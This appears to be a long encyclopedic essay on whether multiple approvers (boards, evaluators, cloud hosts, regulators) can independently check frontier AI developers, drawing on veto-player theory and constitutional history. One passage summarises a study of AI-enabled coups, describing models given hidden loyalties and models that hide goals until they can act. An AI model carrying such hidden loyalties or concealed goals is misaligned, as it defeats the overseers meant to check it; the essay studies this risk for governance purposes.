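# Independence of multi-party authorisation for frontier AI training and deployment

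## What it means to require several approvals

Multi-party authorisation requires several named bodies to approve an action before it goes ahead. Banks apply such rules to vaults and payments, armed forces to nuclear weapons, and computer operators to sensitive systems. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would extend them to frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A company could then train or release such a model only with the agreement of others.

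Requiring several approvals is meant to prevent one company from having sole control over a decision with large consequences. Whether it does so is disputed, largely because of disagreement over how much the approving bodies depend on the developer and on one another. If these bodies get their funding, instructions or information from the same source, their separate approvals may amount to a single decision.

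Suppose a developer has finished training a new model and wants to sell access to it. It first needs approval from all four of these bodies: its own board of directors, an outside evaluator that tests the model for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, the cloud host whose data centres run the model, and a government regulator. The board is part of the developer, the evaluator sees what the developer shows it, and the host earns money when customers use the model. Only the regulator has public authority, and it too has superiors and a budget.

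### Approving, advising and halting

An approver, in the strict sense, is a body whose refusal stops the action. A body that only tests, reports or recommends is an adviser, because the developer can go ahead whatever it finds. Outside evaluation of frontier models is currently mostly advice. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the usual cycle as testing, fixes and more testing, after which the developer decides whether to release the model. The evaluator in the four-approver case does the same work but also has a veto.

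A required approval also differs from a power to halt, which is authority to stop training or release already under way. A regulator that is short of staff or undecided keeps the model off the market if the developer needs its approval, but leaves the model running if it has only a power to halt. A deadline for refusal falls between the two. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, recounts that the 1938 American drug statute gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to deny an unsafe drug. If the agency missed the deadline, the drug could go on sale.

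Two American proposals from November 2026 show how much the procedure for a halt matters. According to an account relayed in UA.News's *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a report from the state governor's administration proposes letting state officials order an immediate halt if they have strong evidence that a catastrophe is close or that people may well lose control of the model. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could challenge it in court afterwards.

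Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. As the law firm Baker Botts explains in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Department of Commerce could seek a halt, and it would first need an order from a federal judge in Washington. The danger would have to be foreseeable and near-term, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. Outside evaluators would have to report imminent dangers to the Department within 72 hours, but would have no power to stop anything themselves.

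Anthropic's draft requires two bodies to agree before the model can be stopped, but nobody outside the company has to agree before it is released. Adding a body whose consent is needed for a halt protects the developer, whereas adding one whose consent is needed for a release restricts it. The number of institutions involved is therefore informative only if one also knows what happens when they fail to agree.

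### Training, internal use and public release

A rule requiring more than one approval could cover several of a developer's decisions, and approval of one need not extend to the rest. *Certified Safe* is a useful early example because its scheme follows a model from planning to sale. The scheme borrows from the US Federal Aviation Administration's procedure for certifying aircraft types, and it would apply to any model whose planned training computation exceeds a high threshold.

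Before training, the developer would apply for a Training Authorization. The application would include a description of the model, a timeline, an estimate of how its capabilities will progress and arrangements for verifying agreed safety and security measures. During monitored training, the regulator would list the requirements for lawful deployment, and the developer would plan experiments to meet each one. The developer could release the model only if the results met every requirement, and the regulator would attach conditions to the release.

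A model would need two approvals under this scheme, but both would come from the same regulator. The second approval would let the regulator review the model again with better evidence, but whoever controlled the regulator would control both approvals.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also separates approval of training from approval of deployment. Regulators might eventually approve particular training runs in advance, as they do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. They would then decide on deployment at what he calls a release gate, where they could demand further tests or safeguards. He would start before training because governments often learn what a model can do only once it exists, when someone may already be able to steal it. Approval before training rests on weaker evidence than approval at the release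 gate, because there is no finished model to examine and approvers have to judge forecasts that come mostly from the developer.

Internal use, when the developer's own staff use the model, comes between training and public release. A rule that covers only release leaves decisions about internal use to the developer. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned deployment, for instance inside the company, as the first challenge to its own scheme. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, treats internal use separately. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, large developers must submit recurring summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, in addition to their deployment disclosures. These are reporting duties and do not give the state a veto.

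Release may also happen in stages. Developers have given their most capable models for cybersecurity work to selected partners before releasing them to the public, or instead of doing so. A rule for the four approvers would have to specify whether these partners count as "the public", because otherwise a developer could supply many large customers without any approval.

### Who can stop a frontier model today

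In the United States, the law still leaves decisions about training and release mainly to the developer, and none of the measures described here makes them conditional on the agreement of several independent bodies. The executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created a voluntary framework and did not authorise mandatory licensing. Officials may be exercising more control in practice. In *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story republished by ChinaTechNews, two people familiar with the matter said that officials were choosing which companies receive the latest models, although a White House official denied that it approves releases. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that the administration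 had not published its framework. State laws in California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and California does not yet have an emergency shutdown power. Jonathan Tam's *United States* adds that Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028 and that federal bills on pre-deployment evaluation and shutdown have not become law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear what they will do about AI. There is less evidence on other jurisdictions, but by NPR's account the European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators without requiring them to.

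### How many must agree

An approval rule sets how many approvers must say yes. Under unanimity, all of them must, so each holds a veto. Under a "k of n" rule, any k of the n approvers are enough, and blocking the action takes n − k + 1 refusals. For example, if a developer needed approval from any two of three bodies, say the evaluator, the host and the regulator, two of them would have to refuse to stop the model's release.

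Some made-up numbers show what is at stake in the choice. Suppose that each of the three wrongly approves an unsafe model one time in ten, wrongly refuses a safe model one time in ten, and errs independently of the others. Under unanimity an unsafe model gets through only if all three err, which happens with probability 0.1³, or once in 1,000 cases. However, at least one of them will wrongly refuse a safe model in about 27 per cent of cases (1 − 0.9³ = 0.271). Under two of three, an unsafe model gets through whenever two or more err:

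3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The same sum gives the chance of blocking a safe model. Compared with unanimity, two of three therefore lets through 28 times as many unsafe models and blocks roughly a tenth as many safe ones. Which rule is better depends on how much worse a dangerous release is than a needless delay. The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the errors are unrelated. If the three bodies always erred together, each kind of mistake would happen one time in ten under either rule, and the second and third approvals would make no difference.

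Control over approvers matters in a similar way. Suppose the evaluator and the host cannot refuse the developer anything. If release requires two of three approvals, the developer can go ahead even if the regulator objects, whereas a unanimity rule would still let the regulator stop the release. A "k of n" rule protects the developer against one unreasonable refusal, but when the remaining approvers are weak, it also protects the developer against one honest refusal. A drafter could reduce this risk by making one approval mandatory, for instance by requiring approval from the regulator and either of the other two. The regulator would then hold a veto, so its independence would matter more.

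### Nuclear weapons, banks and computer security

The best-known rule of this kind is the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. The reference entry *Two-man rule* quotes the US Air Force's stated aim that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" on a weapon or its critical components. To launch a missile from an American silo, the crew must turn two keys within a short interval, in locks too far apart for one person to reach both. A safe with two locks holds the codes for checking a launch order, and each crew member can open only one of the locks.

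Although the practice is associated with nuclear weapons, *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a historical review for Sandia National Laboratories, traces it to the protection of financial assets. Banks still use it and call it dual control. Two employees each hold part of the means to open a vault, or one enters a payment and another confirms it. By 1975 computer scientists had adopted the principle for access to protected information. They argued that once a lock needs two keys, separate people or organisations can hold them, so no single accident or betrayal is enough to open it.

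Cryptographers gave the "k of n" rule a mathematical form in 1979. To require two of three people, one draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at a secret number, then gives each person a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two points determine the line, and so the secret, but one point alone reveals nothing about it. Larger values of k need a curve of higher degree. The scheme was meant for groups whose members distrust one another and have conflicting interests but must still cooperate, a description that fits a developer and its regulator fairly well.

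The military and banking versions address a narrower danger, which is that one member of an organisation will act against it. Both officers in a missile silo serve under the same command and are there to carry out its valid orders, so requiring two keys does not limit the command itself. Similarly, requiring signatures from two of a developer's own employees could stop a rogue engineer from releasing a model, but it would not stop the company from releasing one.

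Two keyholders may offer no more protection than one, even against thieves. Pedersen opens with two robberies. In November 1983 six armed men entered a Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport, where two guards each knew part of the vault combination. An employee working with the robbers had told them which guards these were. The guards gave in after the robbers poured a flammable liquid over them, and the robbers left with three tons of gold. In December 2004 another gang took hostage the family of an official at the Northern Bank in Belfast and the wife of his supervisor. Both men held keys to the vault, and together they let the gang take £26.5 million. Each site had the two keyholders that the rule requires, but one gang could put pressure on both of them.

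### Four kinds of dependence

Violence is an unlikely way to obtain approval for an AI model, but approvers depend on others in more ordinary ways. The four that matter most here are appointment and removal, money, information and access, and infrastructure.

Appointment and removal concern who chooses the people in charge of an approver and who can dismiss them. If a president can dismiss the head of a regulator at will, the regulator will find it hard to refuse a model that the president wants released. Written rules do not capture all such influence. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reinstated its chief executive in November 2026, 11 days after he resigned, and that President Trump had lobbied the board directly. This shows that a government may press a company's board on a question over which the government has no formal say, though it does not prove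 that the lobbying decided the matter. Such pressure matters in the four-approver case because the board and the regulator are supposed to be separate checks.

Money includes fees, grants, investment and expected business. The cloud host loses revenue if it refuses a popular model. Payment in kind also counts. An evaluator may take no fees but rely on free use of a developer's products.

Information and access determine what an approver can know before it decides. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often have just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release. Even an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with access to non-public systems and records, depends on the developer to grant that access. This dependence also spreads easily to other approvers. A regulator without its own testers will read the evaluator's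 report, and the board and the host may read it too, in which case all four decisions rest on one set of tests.

Infrastructure means the technical facilities an approver needs to do its work. An evaluator may have to run its tests on the developer's servers, and a regulator may keep its files with a cloud host that is also one of the approvers. Even if the supplier makes no threats, an outage or a change of terms at the wrong moment could delay or weaken a review.

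A body can be free of the developer in all four respects and still have a common dependency with another approver, such as a shared funder, owner, supplier, superior or source of information. Rules on appointment, removal, funding and conflicts of interest can establish formal independence, and anyone can check them on paper. Actual independence means that a body can and does refuse when the developer or another approver wants approval. This is much harder to observe, because an approver that has never refused a model may lack the power to refuse, or may never have reviewed a model that deserved refusal.

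## The case that only independent approvers limit power

The debate over whether offices that share power can still act as one is much older than AI. In the strictest version of the argument, dividing power among several bodies protects nobody if one of them controls the others. Applied to frontier models, this means that a board, evaluator, cloud host or regulator restrains a developer only if it can withstand the consequences of refusing and has its own reasons to refuse.

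### Rule by one, by a few and by many

The argument started as a theory of why governments go bad. According to Levy (2022), in *The 31st Annual McDonald Lecture in Constitutional Studies*, Aristotle firmly established the idea that the best and most moderate government might combine monarchy, aristocracy and democracy. *The Histories*, by the second-century BC Greek historian Polybius, describes how such a mixture works. Polybius wanted to explain how Rome came to rule nearly the whole known world in less than 53 years, and book 6 gives Rome's constitution as the main reason.

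Polybius thought that every simple form of government becomes corrupt from within. Kingship turns into tyranny, aristocracy into oligarchy and democracy into mob rule, after which people accept a master again and the cycle restarts. Inheritance causes much of this decline, so good first rulers are no safeguard. The nobles who overthrow a tyrant govern well at first, but their sons grow up with power and have no experience of misfortune or of equality with other citizens.

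A mixed constitution slows the decay by giving each element a way to stop the others. In Rome the elements were the senate, the people and the consuls, who commanded the armies. A consul in the field needed the senate's consent to get corn, clothing and pay for his legions, even though he looked like a king, and the senate decided whether to replace him when his year ended. The people could reject his treaties, and he had to account to them for his conduct on leaving office. If even one tribune objected, the senate could not reach a final decision or hold a sitting, and the tribunes had to act as the people wished.

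The people depended on the senate too. A great many citizens had money in public contracts, such as those for repairing buildings or running harbours and mines, and the senate could grant a contractor more time or release him from an impossible job. Senators also judged most civil suits over large sums. Citizens were therefore, in Polybius's words, "very shy of obstructing or resisting its decisions". He counts this dependence as another check, on the people, but it also made them less likely to restrain the senate. A cloud host whose largest customer is the developer has much the same reason to avoid obstructing it.

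Polybius therefore supports the strict view only in part. The three elements of his constitution are far from independent, and they can check one another because each controls something the others need. In his account, the danger comes from an element that needs nothing from the others. He may also oversimplify Rome, since the classicist Frank Walbank finds that Polybius sometimes forces his material into "an over-schematic form".

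### Patronage, separate powers and Federalist 51

In eighteenth-century Britain, King, Lords and Commons were supposed to check one another. In *A Dissertation upon Parties*, a series of essays from the 1730s, Viscount Bolingbroke charged the Crown with using offices, pensions and its growing revenue to win the loyalty of members of Parliament. Bolingbroke was a leading opponent of Robert Walpole's ministry and was himself shut out of office. Nobody in power was proposing to abolish Parliament, which went on meeting, debating and voting taxes, but a member who lived on a Crown salary was unlikely to oppose the Crown. A constitution could therefore keep all its forms yet no longer restrain anyone. David Hume replied that the Crown needed some influence of this kind to resist the power of the Commons.

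Patronage works without instructions. A minister need not tell a pensioner how to vote if both know who pays the pension, so an inquiry that looks only for orders will miss the influence. Likewise, an evaluator that hopes for another contract can soften a report without anyone at the developer asking.

Montesquieu argued in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that liberty is lost when the same person or body makes the laws, carries them out and judges disputes under them. He also distinguished the power to decide something from the power to prevent it, and an approver whose consent is required has the power to prevent. His discussion of Venice is relevant to counting approvals. The city had separate councils for legislating, governing and judging, but he thought they amounted to almost a single power because all their members came from the same nobility.

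James Madison gave the most practical version of this argument in *The Federalist 51*, published in a New York newspaper in February 1788 to support the proposed American constitution. He began by admitting that written boundaries between the departments of government had proved inadequate. His remedy was to arrange the departments so that each would keep the others in their places. Each should have "a will of its own", and its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others and depend on them as little as possible for their pay. If the legislature controlled the judges' salaries, he wrote, their independence in every other respect would be "merely nominal".

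Independent appointment and pay allow officials to resist encroachment but do not give them a reason to. Madison therefore wanted officials to have personal motives to resist as well as the constitutional means. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote, meaning that officials who want power for themselves will defend the powers of their office, even if they do not care about liberty.

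Madison allowed exceptions, which matter for AI because technical knowledge is scarce. Judges need unusual qualifications, so he thought it more important to choose them well than to choose them through a separate channel. He argued that permanent tenure would soon end any sense of dependence on whoever had appointed them. He also wanted all the departments to share one dependency, drawing their authority from the people, though through channels with no communication between them.

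He also doubted whether a veto is enough to protect a weak office. He warned that a president with an absolute veto over legislation might not use it firmly enough on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. He suggested linking the executive to the weaker house of the legislature, so that this house might support the executive's constitutional rights. By the same reasoning, a small evaluator with an absolute veto over a very large company would seldom dare to use it.

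### When one party holds several branches

Madison expected officials to identify with their offices, but political parties gave them another loyalty. "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" (*Harvard Law Review*, 2006), by Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes, argues that competition between the branches of American government depends on which party controls each branch. A member of Congress from the president's party usually gains when the president succeeds. If one party controls both Congress and the presidency, officials keep their constitutional powers to investigate, refuse and impeach, but have little reason to use them.

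Several well-known episodes fit this case. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* lists Watergate, the Church Committee's 1975 inquiry into domestic spying and the Iran-Contra hearings. In each, a Democratic Congress confronted a Republican administration. All four presidential impeachments, in 1868, 1998, 2019 and 2021, also came from a House controlled by the other party. But a list of famous confrontations is weak evidence about how often Congress restrains presidents. It leaves out quiet refusals by a president's own party, which rarely produce hearings, and the many abuses that a hostile Congress did not challenge.

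Elinson (2023), in *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers*, objects that this account underestimates conflict within parties. He studied the Clinton and Trump impeachments and major attempts to change the law on immigration, healthcare and social security, and argues that disagreement inside a party is central to whether Congress can stand up to a president. For example, seven Republican senators voted to convict President Trump in 2021, though they were too few to secure a conviction. In a draft of the article, Elinson adds that congressional majorities opposed to a president have not yet mounted a sustained defence of Congress's powers, even when they have fought him.

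Levinson and Pildes give a reason to judge the independence of AI approvers by whose success the people running them depend on, rather than by the names of the approving bodies. Elinson's findings suggest that this will not settle every case, because people with a common superior can fall out and people with opposed superiors may still not defend their own institutions. The next Congress will provide a rough test, since Democrats will hold both houses under a Republican president. If Levinson and Pildes are right, it should examine the administration's informal control over model releases more closely than the present Congress has.

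### When an added veto changes nothing

In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as a person or body that has to agree before the status quo can change. Under his absorption rule, a new veto player adds no constraint if its preferred position lies among those of the existing veto players.

Suppose a developer must currently wait three months between finishing a model and releasing it, to allow time for testing and repairing faults. The developer would prefer no delay, its board one month, the cloud host two months and the regulator nine. The developer proposes changes to the delay, and each party accepts a change only if it brings the delay closer to its own preference.

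| Veto player | Preferred delay in months | Delays it would accept in place of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0 | From 0 to just under 3 |
| Board | 1 | From 0 to just under 3 |
| Cloud host | 2 | From just above 1 to just under 3 |
| Regulator | 9 | From just above 3 to just under 15 |

A developer that decides alone cuts the delay from three months to zero. If it needs the host's consent, it can cut the delay only to just over one month. The host prefers two months, so it has no reason to accept one month, which is as far from its preference as the present three. Giving the board a veto too changes nothing, because the board accepts every delay that the developer and the host both accept. The regulator's veto blocks any cut, because the regulator prefers nine months and every cut moves the delay further from that.

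The board's veto is redundant whatever the present delay is. Anyone who prefers a shorter delay to the present one must have a preferred delay below the midpoint between the two. For a cut from 3 months to 1.5, the midpoint is 2.25 months. The developer prefers 0 months and the host prefers 2, so both are below it, and the board must be too because its preferred delay lies between theirs. Any further board that prefers a delay between 0 and 2 months would be equally redundant. Tsebelis proves the same for disputes with several dimensions, where an absorbed player's position lies inside the area enclosed by the others' positions.

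The board may still matter if the host has no veto. If the present delay were a month and a half, the board would refuse to go below half a month, while the developer alone would go to zero. The board's consent is redundant in every case only when the developer and the host must both consent as well. A drafter therefore cannot judge an approver without considering who the other approvers are.

The example also shows that a veto cannot force a change. The regulator can keep the delay at three months but cannot lengthen it, because the developer refuses. If the status quo had been no delay, the same rule of unanimous consent would have let the developer block the regulator from imposing one. Tsebelis does not argue for or against vetoes in general, and remarks that people who like the status quo will like whatever makes it hard to change. Requiring approval before release favours caution because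 the status quo is then an unreleased model.

In the same terms, Bolingbroke's complaint is that dependence moves an approver along the line. Suppose the president wants quick releases and can dismiss the head of the regulator, who privately favours a delay of nine months but therefore acts as if one were enough. The regulator now accepts everything the board accepts, and the developer can again cut the delay to just above one month. If the host then gives way because it fears losing the developer's account, the delay falls to zero, and four bodies have consented to the outcome the developer would have chosen alone.

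But absorption can also happen to a body that nobody controls. An evaluator with its own endowment might honestly conclude that one month is enough. Its veto would then be redundant in this dispute, though its independence would matter in a later one if it wanted a longer delay than the others. Madison's independence concerns who can influence an approver, while the absorption rule concerns what the approver wants on a particular question. The strict view needs both, because an approver restrains the developer only if it disagrees with it, and keeps doing so only if it cannot be made to give way.

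Tsebelis applies the rule to the United States as well. He writes that if American parties were perfectly disciplined, one party in control of the House, the Senate and the presidency would make the three institutions a single veto player. If it controlled only two of them, there would be two veto players. Real parties are less disciplined, and he describes the three institutions in 1993–94, when Democrats held them all, as close together but not identical. One-party control therefore weakens the three vetoes but does not fully merge them, because small differences within a party can still block some changes.

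A veto also fails if there is a way round it. In France, a right-wing parliamentary majority wanted to legislate by ordinance, a kind of decree that needs the president's signature. President Mitterrand, a Socialist, refused to sign, so the majority introduced the same measures as ordinary bills, which he could not veto. An AI developer might similarly avoid a veto on public release by supplying a model to selected partners, if that did not require approval.

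The model covers only disagreement over delay, but approvers may also disagree about security, pricing or who gets access. A host that shares the developer's impatience may still insist on better protection against theft of the AI model, and no other approver's veto makes the host's veto redundant on that question. The more issues a decision involves, the less likely one approver's views are to fall entirely within the range of the others'. The model also assumes that each player knows what it wants and what the options are. A like-minded board might notice a fault that everyone else had missed, provided that the approvers do not share the same errors.

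### The argument applied to AI companies

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is one of the most direct recent uses of this reasoning. It examines how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a state. It starts from the old idea that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power through society. Someone organising a coup has to persuade some of these people, and any of them may refuse. AI systems that could do their work and obeyed a single leader would remove this obstacle.

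Forethought illustrates the danger with the example of a company that builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers. Some engineers want the system to observe ethical limits beyond the law, but management overrules them, arguing that this would harm productivity. The finished system follows any legal instruction, including one to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. The company's legal structure is unchanged, but the employees who might have refused such an instruction are gone.

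The same could happen inside an approver. A regulator's examiners and lawyers can object, leak documents or resign. If the regulator replaced most of them with AI systems that followed its director's instructions, anyone wanting its approval would only need to win over the director. And if several approvers used models from the company they were supposed to check, a hidden loyalty in those models could affect all their reviews. Forethought thinks such loyalties are hard to detect, particularly if the developer is technically far ahead of its overseers.

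Its recommendations aim to spread the ability to detect and resist a coup. It recommends that developers have several independent groups test whether models follow their rules, and that they share advanced capabilities with several independent stakeholders. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one provider, build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, and prevent anyone from directing enough military systems to carry out a coup alone. These measures would give approvers some of the means that Madison thought necessary, since a legislature with its own experts can contradict the executive's experts.

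The report describes scenarios involving systems much more capable than those of 2025, supported by demonstrations that a model can hide a goal until it has a chance to act on it. It has no record of AI-enabled coups to draw on. Forethought also concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards while taking power, though no one person could remove some of them, such as government oversight. Formal rules are therefore most useful if adopted early, while the people they bind still need others' cooperation.

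In January 2026 Anthropic published a revised "constitution" for its Claude models, which sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from them. The models are to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. In *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), the political economist Andrew Hall calls the document thoughtful but denies that it is a constitution. Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it. The company can also replace it and retrain the models to follow the new version, so the models' instruction to refuse Anthropic is a weak check on the company.

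Hall compares Anthropic to Frederick the Great, an absolute ruler who believed in religious tolerance and abolished torture. His values did not bind his successors, which is Polybius's point about inherited rule. Anthropic could likewise change through a stock-market listing, a takeover or new leadership. Hall contrasts this with the English settlement after 1688, as the political economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast describe it. The Crown could no longer change taxes or the terms of its loans without Parliament. This constraint lasted because both sides gained more from keeping the bargain than from breaking it. Parliament would fund a monarch who honoured it and could remove one who did not.

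Hall wants outside enforcers for AI companies, which could be courts, regulators, a private trust or an insurer with a right to audit. The company must not be able to dismiss the enforcer or rewrite its contract alone. He cites Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions, as a private example, and he has helped Meta design oversight systems. As a first step, he proposes that Anthropic set up an external board of five to seven members with access to safety evaluations, deployment decisions and internal deliberations. A vote of this board, or a structured petition by employees, could delay a deployment for 90 days pending independent review.

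The board's power to delay would be a real but temporary restraint. It makes the board more than an adviser but less than an approver, because its refusal expires unless someone else can extend it. The employee petition is more original. It gives a say to the people who know most about a model, and it works even if the board is reluctant to act. Both depend on the kind of details that concerned Madison. Since Anthropic would establish the board, much would depend on who replaced its members when their terms ended and whether their pay was guaranteed. Employees who signed a petition would need protection against dismissal. Hall also recognises the competitive disadvantage, and suggests that a company could make its commitment conditional on rivals accepting equivalent limits.

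### Where AI approvers differ from branches of government

American representatives, senators and presidents each face their own voters, and federal judges normally serve for life. A senator who defies the president may lose favours and perhaps the next election, but stays in office until then. Most of the bodies that might approve a frontier model lack such protection. Shareholders or others who control the developer choose its directors. An evaluator can lose its access or its next contract, and the managers of a cloud host answer to investors who want the developer's business. The regulator is the most like a branch of government, but if the president appoints its head and can dismiss that person at will, the head has neither voters nor secure tenure.

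The motives differ as well. In Madison's design an ambitious official gains by defending the office's powers. The regulator's staff may have some of this motive, since an agency that never refuses anything has little importance. An evaluator may want a reputation for rigour, though this helps only if someone other than the developer rewards it. The host sells computing power. A veto over AI models would let it resist the developer, but it has no obvious ambition that doing so would serve.

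Constitutional branches can also put pressure on each other in more than one way. The Roman senate could withhold supplies or refuse a general his triumph. Congress can cut a budget or reject a nominee. This lets a branch respond in proportion and defend itself when another retaliates. An evaluator with a single yes or no must either accept a developer's conduct or stop the release, and will be tempted to let small faults pass. The host is better placed in this respect because the developer needs its data centres, but it can use this leverage only by giving up revenue, and only if the developer cannot move quickly to another provider.

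The separation of powers also divides tasks differently from multi-party AI approval. Waldron's *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice* (2013) contrasts the separation of powers with a single, undifferentiated political decision to do something about a matter. Under the separation of powers, legislators, officials and judges deal with the matter at different stages and ask different questions. AI approvers would often all ask whether the same model is safe enough to release, so the easiest course for later approvers is to adopt the first one's answer. A drafter could counter this by giving each approver a different question. The evaluator might judge dangerous capabilities, the host the security of the model's files, and the regulator the risk to the public.

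These differences make the warning stronger. If a political party can weaken the checks between branches that have separate elections and secure judges, a government or a company should find it easier to weaken checks between bodies that have neither. The remedy is harder to apply here, because evaluators will not be elected. Madison's exception for judges is a more practical precedent. It would allow an interested party to choose an evaluator for its expertise, as long as that party could not later remove it. The evaluator would also need guaranteed funding and access for its whole term, because even an evaluator that cannot be removed has little freedom to refuse if the developer can withhold the money or the model.

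## The case that partly dependent approvers still limit power

Few bodies could meet the strict standard, and those that know enough to judge a frontier model are especially likely to have ties to the companies that build them. A more lenient view accepts such ties, because an approver that would give way under heavy pressure can still make some decisions slower, harder or more public, and a developer that expects this may behave differently. On this view dependence is a matter of degree, and the important question is how dependent an approver can be before nobody takes its refusal seriously.

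### Hume's defence of Crown influence

Bolingbroke had treated every degree of parliamentary dependence on the Crown as a threat to liberty. Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament*, answered him by asking why the House of Commons had not already taken all power. It alone could grant money, and the king's veto over laws had become little more than a formality. The House could have attached conditions to each grant and so stripped the Crown of its powers one by one. Hume thought anyone designing a constitution should assume that politicians are knaves, who would have used grants in this way.

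Hume thought the members' private interests held the House back. The Crown had many offices and honours to give, so most members would have lost by destroying the Crown. Together with the honest members, who needed no inducement, they gave it enough votes to preserve the constitution. Hume concluded that some dependence was inseparable from mixed government, and that Bolingbroke's party should have asked how much was dangerous. He did not defend private bribery, and he doubted that anyone could set the right amount of dependence, because the same patronage might be too much for an ambitious king and too little for a weak one.

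Hume's argument gives the lenient view only limited support. Crown influence restrained the Commons, which Hume considered the strongest body. An evaluator that depends on a developer is usually the weaker of the two, so its dependence strengthens the party that needs restraining. Hume's reasoning fits a powerful regulator better, because a regulator that needs the developer's technical help has a reason not to refuse models arbitrarily.

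### Madison's limits on mixing powers

Critics of the proposed American constitution complained that it mixed the legislative, executive and judicial departments. Madison, in *The Federalist 47* (January 1788), replied that they had misread Montesquieu. Montesquieu's model was Britain, where the king could veto laws and appointed the judges, so Madison argued that Montesquieu could not have meant that departments should have no "partial agency" in each other's work. Madison took him to mean that liberty was lost only when the same hands held the whole power of two departments. None of the American states had kept the departments fully apart either. Maryland's constitution declared that they should be "forever separate and distinct", yet let the legislature appoint the executive.

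In *The Federalist 48*, Madison argued that some mixing of powers was necessary, because the written boundaries between the branches of government would hold only if each branch had some constitutional control over the others. But he also argued that no branch should have "an overruling influence" over another.

The distinction between partial agency and overruling influence is probably the best basis for the lenient view. A developer that nominates one of an evaluator's five directors has a partial say in the evaluator's work. A developer that can cut off access to the model just before a decision has overruling influence. The direction of control also matters, since a veto gives the approver some control over the developer, while a fee gives the developer some control over the approver.

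Madison's own evidence suggests that partial influence can easily become overruling influence. Virginia's constitution required separate departments but left judges and executive officers dependent on the legislature for their living. Madison quoted Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of the state, who wrote that if the legislature took over their powers, "no opposition is likely to be made".

### How a dependent approver can restrain a developer

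A required approval obliges the developer to explain its plans to people who did not make them. The developer may drop some plans rather than defend them, and a count of refusals would miss these. The approver needs time, expertise and a right to ask questions for the requirement to have this effect, and it fails when the developer controls the answers. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, describes this weakness at OpenAI, where the board relied on information from safety groups whose members the company's leadership appointed. Caputo argues that such groups will be largely ineffective unless their members are protected against removal, the board ratifies their appointments, and their funding does not depend on the company's growth.

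An approver may also have leverage because the developer wants its approval. Inspectors general from five parts of the US government reviewed a warrantless surveillance programme in the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009). In a passage quoted in emptywheel's *Working thread on warrantless wiretapping IG report* (2009), officials explained why the Attorney General certified the programme although no law required it. They said his certification gave the programme "a sense of legitimacy" and reassured the National Security Agency, which was doing something new. A developer's customers and insurers might want similar reassurance, and an evaluator could insist on changes before giving it. But the case also shows the danger of relying on a dependent approver, because the Attorney General served the president whose programme he was certifying.

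If approvers must give written reasons, others can use them later. In 1783 and 1784 a council of censors in Pennsylvania compared the legislature's acts with the state constitution. It found flagrant violations, including changes to judges' salaries, which the constitution had fixed. The council had not prevented any of this, but members on both sides accepted most of the facts. A court or regulator could likewise compare an evaluator's warnings with what the developer did next. This requires a copy of the warnings outside the developer's control and someone with the right to read it. The record is of little use if it stays confidential or if approvers, expecting scrutiny, write down almost nothing.

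Approvers can also alert the public to a problem by refusing or resigning. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an AI ethics board that could only advise. According to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the board voted 8–4 against even a narrow trial of Taser-equipped drones. A few weeks later, on 2 June 2022, Axon announced a much broader plan to put such drones in schools and public places, linked to surveillance cameras. Nine members resigned publicly on 6 June. Axon's chief executive had said the week before that he was pressing ahead, as PBS reported in *Company halts plans for Taser drone after 9 members of its ethics board resign*, but the company then paused development. The digital rights group EFF (2022) credited public protest as well as the board, so the effect of the resignations alone is unknown.

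The nine were free to publish their reasons, and at least some had careers outside Axon, including one who was a litigation director at EFF. Employees who have signed confidentiality agreements, or whose savings are in company shares, are in a weaker position. Resigning also ends an insider's access and may simply remove an obstacle to what they opposed. Caputo reports that almost half of OpenAI's AI safety researchers left after the company replaced the board that had dismissed its chief executive in 2023, and that their teams were largely dismantled.

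Auditors and scientists who expect to work for others later may resist a client to protect their professional reputation. This motive works only if outsiders learn who approved what and future employers value rigour. It fails if the only likely employers are a few developers that prefer lenient evaluators, or if a missed danger never comes to light. It is also weaker when decisions are collective. Hume thought that honour restrains people less when they act in a body, because their own side will approve of them. Madison suggested that Pennsylvania's large executive council took unauthorised measures more freely because no member was individually responsible. Publishing each approver's vote would help by making individual responsibility visible.

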